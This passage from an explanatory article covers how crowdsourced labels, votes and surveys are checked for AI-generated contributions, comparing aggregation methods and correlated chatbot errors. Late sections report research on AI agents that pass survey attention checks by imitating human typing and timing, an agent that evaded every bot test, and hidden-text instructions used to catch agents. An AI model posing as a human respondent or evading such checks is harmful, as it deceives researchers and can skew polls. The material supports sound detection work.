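With a synthetic share *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is:

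ps / ( ps + (1 − p)f )

The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Share of submissions that are synthetic | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10,000 |
| 30% | 270,000 | 7,000 | 97% | 30,000 |

Nobody knows what share of the photographs in a volunteer wildlife archive is synthetic, but the first row is a reasonable illustration. If reviewers hid every flagged picture, they would hide about eleven genuine ones for each fake. In an archive the size of iNaturalist's, with over 610 million images, the detector would flag about 6.6 million. Checking them at 30 seconds each, the average for eBird's reviewers, would take about 55,000 hours, and deciding whether a picture is generated may take much longer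 than 30 seconds.

This example also overstates how well image detectors work. If 0.1% of images were synthetic and a detector performed as Gemini-3.8-Flash did in Yu and colleagues' study, fewer than 4% of the images it flagged would be synthetic.

A paid writing task may be closer to the last row. In the 2023 experiments with paid summaries, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used an LLM when nothing discouraged them. At that rate, one in 40 flagged texts would still have been written by a person, and about 4% of the texts that the detector passed would be LLM-generated.

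The average can also hide unfairness to particular groups. Suppose the false-positive rate is 10% for people writing in a second language, and 30% of them use an LLM, the same share as everyone else. About one in five flags in that group would then be wrong. The number of flags is also not an estimate of the number of fakes, although an audit can correct the count for known detector errors.

### Why a vote gives a text detector nothing to examine

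A text detector combines weak evidence from each of the hundreds of word choices in a 500-word answer. A preference vote gives it only one choice to examine, and an honest person could pick either answer. Species names picked from a list have the same problem.

If 30% of voters let a chatbot decide, and it picks answer A 90% of the time while the other voters pick A 60% of the time, a vote for A has a 39% chance of coming from a chatbot user, compared with 30% for all votes. Removing every vote for A would discard about three honest votes for every two from the chatbot. Organisers can learn more from a contributor's votes on many items, but they need methods that work on the labels alone.

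A text detector can examine the written reason for a vote, but these reasons are usually short. It also cannot test the vote itself, and a chatbot may have supplied either one without the other.

### When to reject and when to look closer

A detector score alone can justify leaving a text out of a dataset if the rules ban AI writing, the text is long enough, synthetic answers are common, and the detector has rarely flagged genuine texts from similar contributors. If the flag is wrong, the organisers lose one text, and they can still pay the contributor.

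Jabarian and Imas suggest starting with a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the organisers will accept. The organisers then set the detector's threshold to stay under the cap and measure how many fakes it still catches. In their tests, Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing many more fakes. A project should check separately that the detector stays under the cap for second-language writers.

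Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is low requires a large sample of genuine texts, such as ones written before ChatGPT or under supervision. If a detector flags none of *n* independent texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, that limit is 0.6%, or somewhat higher because passages by the same author are not independent. A rate of 0.6% is tolerable when 30% of submissions are synthetic. When only 0.1% are synthetic, a detector with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be right. To show that the rate was that low, organisers would need more than 3,300 genuine texts with none flagged.

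Refusing payment or banning someone requires more evidence than a detector score. This could be a record of pasting, earlier drafts, or a conversation in which the contributor can't explain the answer. Karr and colleagues recommend the same for students. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM answers, 17 had rejected submissions, 7 had withheld payment, and 12 had kept suspect answers in the data with a label. Labelling is often the better choice when the evidence is weak, because later users can compare results with and without the suspect answers.

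On a volunteer wildlife site, an image detector's score should only prompt a closer look. It is most useful where fakes are more likely than average, such as among first records for a region or pictures from an account whose style has suddenly changed. If 10% of the pictures in such a group were synthetic, 91% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct, and the reviewer could ask the contributors of the flagged pictures for their original files.

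A low detector score should not exempt a record from review. In Yu and colleagues' collection, 37% of the AI images were classified as real by at least three-quarters of the detectors, so running a second detector may add little.

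## Combining several people's judgements

A single vote gives a detector almost nothing to examine, so most projects ask several people about the same item and combine their answers, which is called aggregation. This works well against honest mistakes, because different people tend to make different ones, but less well when contributors get their answers from the same chatbot or app.

### Counting votes

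The simplest method is a majority vote. If an odd number *n* of people answer a two-way question, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the majority is right with probability:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. When there are more than two possible answers, the one with the most votes wins, even if that is less than half.

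Snapshot Serengeti uses this method. Its volunteers name the animals in pictures from automatic cameras in Tanzania, and an average of 27 people looked at each picture. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared the winning answers with experts' answers for 3,829 pictures and found 97.9% agreement. Individual experts agreed with the final expert verdict 96.6% of the time.

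A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, five together about 90%, and ten about 95%. If the volunteers' mistakes had been independent, five together would have been right 97% of the time. They probably fell short because some pictures are hard for everyone. Mistakes that contributors share are called correlated errors. They were common long before chatbots, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

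Accuracy also varied by species. The volunteers' combined answer was always right for giraffes, but only 70% of the time for jackals and 50% for aardwolves. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy remained poor even with 30 votes.

Swanson and colleagues used disagreement as a warning sign. For a picture that received *S* different answers, with shares *p*ᵢ, they calculated:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

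Evenness is 1 when the volunteers' votes are spread equally and is set to 0 when everyone agrees. The winning answer was right for 99.8% of pictures scoring below 0.5, but for only 71% of those above 0.75. Experts can therefore concentrate on the disputed pictures. But if several volunteers copy the same wrong answer, evenness falls and the picture is less likely to reach an expert.

iNaturalist asks for more than a bare majority. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* gives this score for each proposed name:

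score = agreeing identifications / (agreeing + disagreeing identifications)

iNaturalist's software labels a record with the most specific name that has at least two identifications and a score above two-thirds. If two people say kingsnake and one says rattlesnake, kingsnake scores exactly two-thirds and fails, so the record is labelled only as a snake. A third vote for kingsnake raises its score to three-quarters, which is enough. iNaturalist favours dissenters slightly because it has found they are often correct.

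### Giving some people less weight

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to describe the shapes of galaxies in telescope pictures. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) reports on more than 16 million classifications by 83,943 people, with a median of 44 per galaxy in the main sample. The organisers gave less weight to volunteers who often disagreed with the rest.

They first gave each vote a consistency score. Suppose the three possible answers to a question received 70%, 20% and 10% of the votes. A vote for the first answer scores (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8, because the volunteer agreed with the 70% who chose it, the 80% who did not choose the second answer, and the 90% who did not choose the third. A vote for the third answer scores only 0.4. The volunteer's average score, κ, then determines their weight:

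w = min(1, (κ/0.6)^8.5)

Volunteers with an average of 0.6 or more kept full weight. An average of 0.5 gave a weight of about 0.21, and 0.4 gave about 0.03. The organisers recalculated the vote shares with these weights and repeated the process. About 95% of volunteers kept full weight, and about 1% ended up with less than 0.01.

The adjustment usually changes little. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) found that its largest effect came from a few volunteers who called every galaxy an artifact (a flaw in the image). That answer ends the task quickly, so they could submit many classifications. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016) credits the weights with filtering out random and malicious participants, but a later round, described in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), omitted the weights because they would have affected so few people. A volunteer who copied a reasonably accurate chatbot would keep full weight.

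Weights also cannot correct an error that nearly everyone makes. Distant galaxies look small and dim, which hides their spiral arms, so volunteers tend to call them smooth. *Galaxy Zoo 2* assumed that distant galaxies have the same mix of shapes as nearby ones of similar size and brightness, and adjusted the vote shares to match. The adjustment required knowledge of astronomy, since the mistake could not be detected from the votes alone.

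### Estimating error rates and answers together

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each person is without an answer key. It gives each contributor a table of error rates, such as how often they say "jackal" when the animal is an aardwolf. The calculation usually goes like this:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's answers with these guesses to estimate their error rates.
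3. Use the error rates to work out new probabilities for the true answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is *k* is proportional to:

P(k) × P(first person's answer | k) × P(second person's answer | k) × …

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if people's mistakes are independent given the true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out this assumption.

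When a question has two equally common answers and each person recognises both equally well, the model amounts to a weighted vote. Someone who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for someone who guesses at random. A person who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, more than the combined weight of five people who are right 60% of the time (0.41 each).

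The extra complexity does not always help. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which a plain majority did better with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. An annotator's rating also depends on who else answered the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a good annotator who looks doubtful because three of the five others who answered the same items are very unreliable. Organisers can avoid some of this by basing annotators' weights on items with known answers.

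### Five labellers and one model

Suppose five people answer a two-way question and each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Now suppose two of them copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time. When the model is right, the majority is right unless all three independent people are wrong, which gives 0.8 × 0.992. When the model is wrong, all three must be right to outvote it, which gives 0.2 × 0.512. Adding these, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If three people copy the model, they always form the majority, so the result is right 80% of the time, no better than one person.

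Each contributor is still right 80% of the time, so a check on individual accuracy would find nothing wrong. The last two columns of this table show that organisers gain less than they should from a stricter rule that accepts an answer only when at least four of the five agree, as iNaturalist's two-thirds rule would require.

| Labellers | Majority is right | Items with at least four in agreement | Of those, share that are right |
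|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent | 94.2% | 74.4% | 99.1% |
| Two copy the model | 89.6% | 73.8% | 97.2% |
| Three copy the model | 80.0% | 84.0% | 91.4% |

With three copiers, more items pass and more of them are wrong. An organised group of voters could have the same effect without using AI.

Copying a more accurate model can improve the majority answer. If the model is right 95% of the time and two of the five people copy it, the majority is right 96.8% of the time, more often than with five independent people. A project that only wants correct species names might accept the copying, although it would still overestimate how many people had checked each answer.

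### Different chatbots, similar mistakes

People who copy answers from chatbots may not all use the same one, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For one pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, the figure was more than 99%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

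Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench test set. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

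Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A bank of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, was equivalent to about 3.5. In the five-labeller example, two copiers reduce the effective number to 3.6, and three reduce it to 2.3. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate would vary by chance, not how often the majority will be right.

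Sometimes a majority vote did no better than the individual models. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Including three Gemini models and five smaller open models added more independent evidence, but crowd workers with a choice of chatbots would probably use the leading ones.

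Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, one system seemed significantly better when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

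The evidence on written answers is more disputed. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver, a sameness they called an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 other models and found 37 different comparisons, although 80.5% of the 750 answers used the river. They also point out that time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. A project that received hundreds of river metaphors would therefore have reason to be suspicious, but it would need to know how often people choose that metaphor.

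### How Dawid-Skene can favour copiers

The Dawid-Skene model estimates people's accuracy from their agreement with the estimated truth, which copiers help to determine. In the example with two copiers and three independent people, each right 80% of the time, the model first compares everyone's answers with the majority answer. The copiers agree with it 89.1% of the time and the others 78.9%, because each copier's answer always gets a second vote from the other copier.

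The copiers therefore get a weight of 2.10 each and the others 1.32. The two copiers have a total weight of 4.21 and the three independent people 3.95, so the copiers now win even when everyone else disagrees with them. As the process repeats, the copiers' estimated accuracy rises towards 100%, while the others' falls to 68%, which is how often they agree with the AI model. The final answers are right 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a plain majority vote.

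A project that dismissed its lowest-rated contributors would then dismiss the three people who did the work. This is less likely when there are many independent contributors and only a few copiers, because the majority answer is a better starting point and the copiers have less influence on it.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs an example in which two of three judges usually vote alike and the third usually differs from them. For a single item with an unusual combination of votes, a method that assumes independence assigns one answer a 97% probability when the correct probability is 4%, even if the method is given each judge's exact error rates.

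Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between two judges who usually vote alike counts for less. They tested it with six LLM judges:

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Method allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is the summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

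The six judges answered large numbers of items and always used the same model. In a crowd, a contributor may answer 20 items and use a chatbot for only six, which leaves far less evidence about who votes alike. Even with good data, a correction may not be worthwhile. Hossain and colleagues built a program to choose between a majority vote and more specialised methods, and it chose the majority vote on all eight outside datasets.

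Researchers were studying copying among crowd workers before chatbots were common. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) models workers who take some or all of their answers from others. Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying when a question has many possible wrong answers, because two honest people are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so organisers need to compare many more items. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents ways to detect strongly dependent sources without an answer key. Such methods can find people who vote alike, but they can't identify the cause, which might be a shared chatbot, training or taste.

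### Pl@ntNet and its model's votes

Pl@ntNet is an app that identifies plants from photographs. Its AI model suggests names and shows similar pictures, and the user accepts a suggestion or enters another name. Other users can then vote on the record. Accepted records train the next version of the model. *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (Lefort, Affouard and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with over 6 million users and 20 million observations of nearly 46,000 species.

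Pl@ntNet weights users by how many species they have identified correctly. A species counts fully if the user named it in a validated record of their own, and one-tenth if they only voted for it on other people's records. If the total, after rounding, is *n*, the user's weight is:

w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

A newcomer has a weight of 0.74. Someone with eight species has about 2.05, and someone with 100 has about 8.23. A record becomes valid when the winning name has a total weight of at least 2 and at least 70% of the weight on that record. Three newcomers who agree can therefore validate a record, and so can one person with eight species. If someone with 100 species names a plant and five newcomers reject that name, the record becomes invalid.

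The weights and the names judged correct depend on each other, so the software recalculates each in turn, much as Dawid-Skene does. The full Dawid-Skene model would be impractical here because it would have to estimate about 100 trillion numbers for the 11,425 species and 823,251 users in the part of the database that Lefort and colleagues studied. They also chose not to weight people by agreement, because botanists often identify plants that few other users know and would have received less weight than the average user.

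They compared several methods on 26,811 observations that at least one of 98 known experts had identified. Pl@ntNet's method matched the experts 99% of the time, a plain majority vote 97%, and a simplified version of iNaturalist's two-thirds rule 60%. The two-thirds rule scored so low mainly because it needs two votes, and the test counted every undecided record as wrong. The combined votes also seem to have included the experts' own, which would favour a method that gives experts more weight.

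The difference was clearer on the 1,263 observations where users disagreed. Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90% of the species experts had found, compared with 71% for majority voting and 41% for the two-thirds rule.

Lefort and colleagues then counted the AI model's own predictions as votes. When they treated the model as an ordinary user, its weight grew until it outweighed the human users, and the next model would have learned mostly from the previous one's predictions. Under the formula, a model that earned one-tenth credit for 10,000 species would have a weight of about 28, as much as 38 newcomers combined.

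They tried three ways to limit its influence:

- *Fixed weight.* The model always has a weight of 1.7, which is too little to validate a record alone but enough to challenge two moderately experienced users.
- *Objections only.* The model has the same weight, but can only make a record invalid.
- *Confident votes only.* The model has the same weight, but votes only when its confidence in a name passes a threshold.

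The third method worked best, with a threshold of 70%. But the model was overconfident in its highest-scoring predictions on disputed records, so Lefort and colleagues recommend correcting its confidence scores before using this method.

Pl@ntNet could limit the model's votes because it could identify them. If a thousand users accept the model's suggestions without checking them, their votes count as human votes and no limit applies. Those users' votes may also gain weight, since accepting a correct suggestion earns the same credit as recognising the plant.

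iNaturalist has considered reputation weights too. In a post about an experiment on identification quality, it called its Research Grade threshold "pretty naive". But it worried that earned reputations might turn identification into a game, or leave people wondering why one record had qualified and another had not.

### Accepting the name an app suggests

People who accept a suggested name are usually not trying to deceive anyone. Many are beginners who reasonably think the app knows more than they do. They have made their own judgement if they look at the photo, compare it with others and agree, but their vote adds no evidence if they accept the name without looking.

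Independent judgement matters most when a record has few votes. Suppose an uploader and a second person each choose independently between two species and are right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of records, and 94% of those are right. If the second person always accepts the uploader's choice, they agree on every record, but only 80% are right. On iNaturalist, two matching species names can be enough for Research Grade, even if the first came from the app and the second from someone who clicked "Agree".

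Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found people rely too much on AI suggestions, even wrong ones. The evidence from iNaturalist is more anecdotal. A writer on iNaturalist's blog hoped that a rule change would lead fewer people to click "Agree?" just to move a record to species level. In the forum thread *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?*, one user described the label as a sign that someone else had clicked the agree button. The user who posted the generated spider in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* thought that many identifiers rely on existing names, which could help a plausible fake reach Research Grade. None of the three measured how often people simply agree with an existing name, and iNaturalist has estimated that 95% of Research Grade records are correct.

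A project could measure the influence of the app's suggestion and earlier names by hiding both from a random sample of identifiers. If people agree with the app 95% of the time when they see its answer and 80% when they don't, the suggestion is influencing them. Experts would then have to check some of the records to find out whether that influence makes the names more accurate.

### Keeping preference votes or merging them

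The methods above assume that each item has a correct answer, which is reasonable when people are identifying an aardwolf or classifying a galaxy. When applied to preferences, these methods can treat a difference in taste as an error.

Disagreement can be informative even on labelling tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts that other people had already labelled. Two randomly chosen answers from the crowd were 10 percentage points more likely to differ on texts that had divided the earlier labellers than on texts they had labelled unanimously. However, the crowd workers agreed less with the earlier labellers overall, so some of their disagreement was probably due to carelessness.

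The Dawid-Skene model can do particular harm to minority tastes. In the earlier example, 900 people prefer formal answers and 100 prefer friendly ones, and each person chooses their favourite style 80% of the time. The model would treat the formal answer as correct and estimate that the 100 are right only 20% of the time. Their votes would have a negative weight of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so each vote they cast for a friendly answer would count as evidence for the formal one.

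A plain majority does less damage, but it still discards information. If 60% of people prefer one answer in the first comparison and 95% do in the second, merging the votes records both simply as wins. With the individual votes, a reward model can learn the difference. For a share *p* who prefer the first answer and a gap *d* between the two answers' scores, the average training loss is:

−[ p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)) ]

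The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals *p*, so the best gap d is 0.41 for the 60% comparison and 2.94 for the 95% one. After merging, *p* is 1 in both cases, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Keeping the individual votes does not remove those copied from a chatbot. Suppose people are evenly divided on a question and five of them vote. If they vote independently, at least four will agree 37.5% of the time. If three copy the same chatbot and the other two vote independently, the figure rises to 75%, so a question that divides people will often look settled. Organisers might then conclude that people's tastes differ less than they do.

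The overall vote share can also hide who disagrees. A 60–40 split might come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, or from people who hardly care either way. To tell these cases apart, organisers need to know which votes came from the same person, and ideally something about that person's language or background. Collecting this information creates a privacy risk. Even with it, a reward model that gives each answer a single score will learn only an average.

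Merging votes suits the factual part of a comparison better, such as whether an answer gives the right date. For matters of taste, organisers can publish a merged result for convenience and keep the individual votes, with a code instead of each contributor's name. If they later discover that a contributor copied a chatbot, they can remove that person's votes and recount. If they had kept only the merged result, they would have to collect the votes again.

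## Scoring contributors with and without known answers

The Dawid-Skene model estimates contributors' reliability from their agreement with one another, so people who copy the same chatbot can appear the most reliable. Organisers can avoid this by mixing in known-answer items (tasks whose correct answers they already know) and counting how many each contributor gets right.

Stardust@home used such items in a search for interstellar dust. A NASA spacecraft had carried trays of aerogel, a very light solid in which a dust grain leaves a microscopic track. According to *Stardust Interstellar Preliminary Examination I* (2014), more than 30,000 volunteers made over 90 million searches of about a million microscope views, and the project identified 69 tracks. Tracks were so rare that a volunteer who reported nothing would almost always have been right, so the organisers planted calibration images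 and measured the share of tracks in them that each person found. Organisers can use that share to work out how many people should look at each view. If every volunteer finds 60% of tracks and they work independently, the chance that ten of them all miss the same track is about 1 in 10,000.

### One vote in Space Warps

The Space Warps project asked volunteers to look for gravitational lenses, massive galaxies whose gravity bends light from objects behind them into arcs or repeated images. About 37,000 people made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 pictures (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). The organisers expected roughly one lens in every 5,000 pictures.

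Two in five of the pictures shown to a new volunteer were tests, and the share fell to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience. Half of the tests were real survey pictures to which software had added a simulated lens, and the other half were real pictures in which experts had found no lens. Volunteers knew that some pictures were tests but not which ones, and they learned immediately after each test whether they had got it right.

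The software kept two numbers for each volunteer: the share of simulated lenses they had marked, and the share of empty pictures they had correctly passed over. Both started at 0.5 and changed as the volunteer did more tests. The software then used Bayes' rule to work out how much that volunteer's vote should change the probability that a new picture contained a lens:

P(lens | vote) = P(vote | lens) P(lens) / [ P(vote | lens) P(lens) + P(vote | no lens) P(no lens) ]

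Suppose a volunteer has marked 9 of 10 simulated lenses and passed over 8 of 10 empty pictures, and now marks a lens in a new picture. The probability before the vote is 0.0002. Ignoring the allowance that Space Warps made for small numbers of tests, the probability afterwards is:

(0.9 × 0.0002) / (0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.0009

The vote multiplies the odds by 4.5, but a lens is still very unlikely. The picture would need eight such votes in a row to pass the project's 95% threshold for a candidate. If equally good volunteers pass over the picture instead, each vote divides the odds by eight. Four of these votes bring the probability below 1 in 10 million, the point at which Space Warps stopped showing a picture.

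A volunteer who never marks anything votes "no lens" on every picture, which is wrong for every simulated lens and right for every empty picture. These votes don't depend on what the picture contains, so the formula leaves the probability unchanged. A volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the software learns to treat their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

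In the first round, the system found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave every volunteer the same fixed weight instead, it never found as many as 80% of them, and in a harder second round it stayed below 60%. They expected to find a smaller share of the real lenses, because they had removed simulated ones that were too hard to see, and known-answer items measure skill only on similar material.

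### Earned reputation on iNaturalist

Experts can also supply the known answers afterwards. In 2017, iNaturalist asked experts to identify observations without seeing the names that other users had given them. In the first 1,156 comparisons, the expert's name matched or refined the existing one 88% of the time and contradicted it 8% of the time. In the other 4%, the expert gave a less specific name. With over 3,000 comparisons, 92% of the names were correct.

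iNaturalist then tested whether identifiers' past records predicted these results. A "win" meant that someone had been the first to suggest a name that other users later accepted. A "fail" meant that other users had disagreed. iNaturalist added up the wins and fails of everyone who had identified an observation, counting only their record with that group of organisms, and fitted a statistical model:

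| Combined record of the identifiers | Estimated chance that the name is right |
|---|---|
| No wins, no fails | 96% |
| 200 wins, no fails | 99% |
| 10 wins, 10 fails | 62% |

Compared with the estimate for contributors with no record, the estimate is only three points higher for those with a long, clean record but 34 points lower for those with a mixed one. Reputation therefore seems more useful for identifying doubtful contributors than for confirming good ones.

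The reputations were based on other users' opinions and then tested against the experts' answers. One commenter pointed out that an expert who corrects a common mistake can get fails because few others know the right name. Under the same rules, someone who always accepts an app's suggestion will get wins whenever other users accept it too.

The experts' identifications were sometimes wrong too. One participant, who identified plants, reported getting two or three wrong in every 50 during the experiment, more than usual, because the blind test hid the observers' notes on things like habitat and scent. Another participant recommended testing the experts on observations with known answers.

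### Catching carelessness

Paid surveys use a similar device, the trap question, whose honest answer is almost certainly "no". Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024. The survey asked whether they used an invented social network called Fizzypress, had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. One in ten claimed to have visited the station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

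Removing that 18% reduced the share of respondents who had said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions from 7% to 1%. Anyone answering truthfully would have said yes to far fewer. The share of irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answers to an open question fell from 12% to 7%, so the traps missed some respondents who gave poor answers.

Checking identities worked worse. Mercer also tried keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter database, and the share of respondents who habitually answered yes rose to 12%. People who refused to give their details had been more careful than those who agreed, and some careless respondents gave details that matched.

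The trap questions flagged a larger share of people who said they were Hispanic than of people who said they were non-Hispanic white, by 22 percentage points. Mercer thinks many of the flagged people who said they were Hispanic were lying, since insincere respondents tend to claim membership of certain groups. A preference project that recruits people from under-represented groups could therefore attribute careless votes to those groups.

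For preference data, a known-answer item might be a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong or ignores the question. Suppose contributors see ten such pairs and must get at least nine right. Someone guessing has a 1% chance of passing. An honest contributor who is right 85% of the time has a 54% chance. A contributor who lets a chatbot choose has an 81% chance if the chatbot is right 92% of the time, which is realistic because three leading models were right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs. The test removes nearly all the guessers, but it also removes honest people more often than chatbot users.

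### An AI survey-taker that passes the checks

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks were meant to catch human error, whereas LLMs can reliably follow complex instructions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test how many of these checks it could pass. One part reads the survey page, including pictures and transcribed sound, and enters answers with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is an LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, which receives an invented age, education, income and home state, a record of its earlier answers, and about 500 words of general instructions. Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new identity each time.

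| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 standard attention checks, 6,000 attempts in all | Passed 99.8%, with 10 errors |
| Questions about impossible experiences, such as visiting the moon | No false claims |
| Tasks that are easy for an LLM but hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code | Declined 97.7% |
| "Type 17 if you are human, or the first five digits of pi if you are an LLM" (paraphrased) | Typed 17 every time |

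Researchers call the hard tasks in the third row reverse shibboleths, because succeeding at them reveals the AI. The 97.7% is less impressive than it looks, since Westwood had adjusted the instructions using questions of this kind, though not using the attention checks. The agent also named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high, and a researcher might notice this mistake. It still matched its knowledge to its invented education, scoring 95.5% as a postgraduate and 30% as someone who had not finished high school.

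A one-sentence instruction never to answer in a way that was negative toward China cut the share of runs in which the agent named China as America's main military rival from 86.3% to 11.7%. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such AI respondents could have changed who led in each of seven national polls taken just before the 2024 presidential election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

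### How much of this happens in practice

Westwood's tests did not require the agent to join a survey company's panel or keep an account there. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who gets help from an LLM, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that completes surveys on a managed panel with no human involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third would have to build a believable history while the company watches its device, account details and behaviour. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their distinction still seems sound, because it is easier for an agent to pass a test once than to maintain an identity on a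 panel.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint, funded by Prolific, that looked for AI agents in survey data from 13 companies. Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots scored better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test the detector.

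### Tests that still separate people from agents

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests flagged many agents and fewer than 2% of the people:

- *Typing behaviour*, such as an unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes.
- *A reverse shibboleth in several parts.*
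- *Two hidden instructions*, written in transparent text that an agent reads and a person doesn't see. One asks for an unlikely choice and the other for unlikely wording.
- *reCAPTCHA v3*, Google's automatic check for bots.

The five checks on the list test for differences between how AI and people work through a page, and they do not depend on AI being less capable than people. The list excludes attention checks and questions about impossible events.

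Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that worked alone. They also flagged all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. On the seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those respondents may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

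One further expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid only $1. Nobody would use it to earn money at that price, but someone who wanted to change a survey's result might, and the cost of running models may fall. The tests are therefore likely to work only while their details stay secret. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues advise researchers to vary them and keep developing new ones.

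They also warn that the tests may miss people who use an LLM to help with their own answers. When a person helped the ChatGPT Atlas agent, the tests flagged only 67% of its surveys, although a flaw in the survey design may have lowered that figure. People may often use LLMs this way. In a pilot study on Prolific, described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

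In a preference task, people only click on an answer, which provides little data for most of these tests. They can also consult a chatbot on a phone without passing it any hidden text.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Peer prediction takes a different approach. It scores contributors by how their answers relate to other people's, without using correct answers at all.

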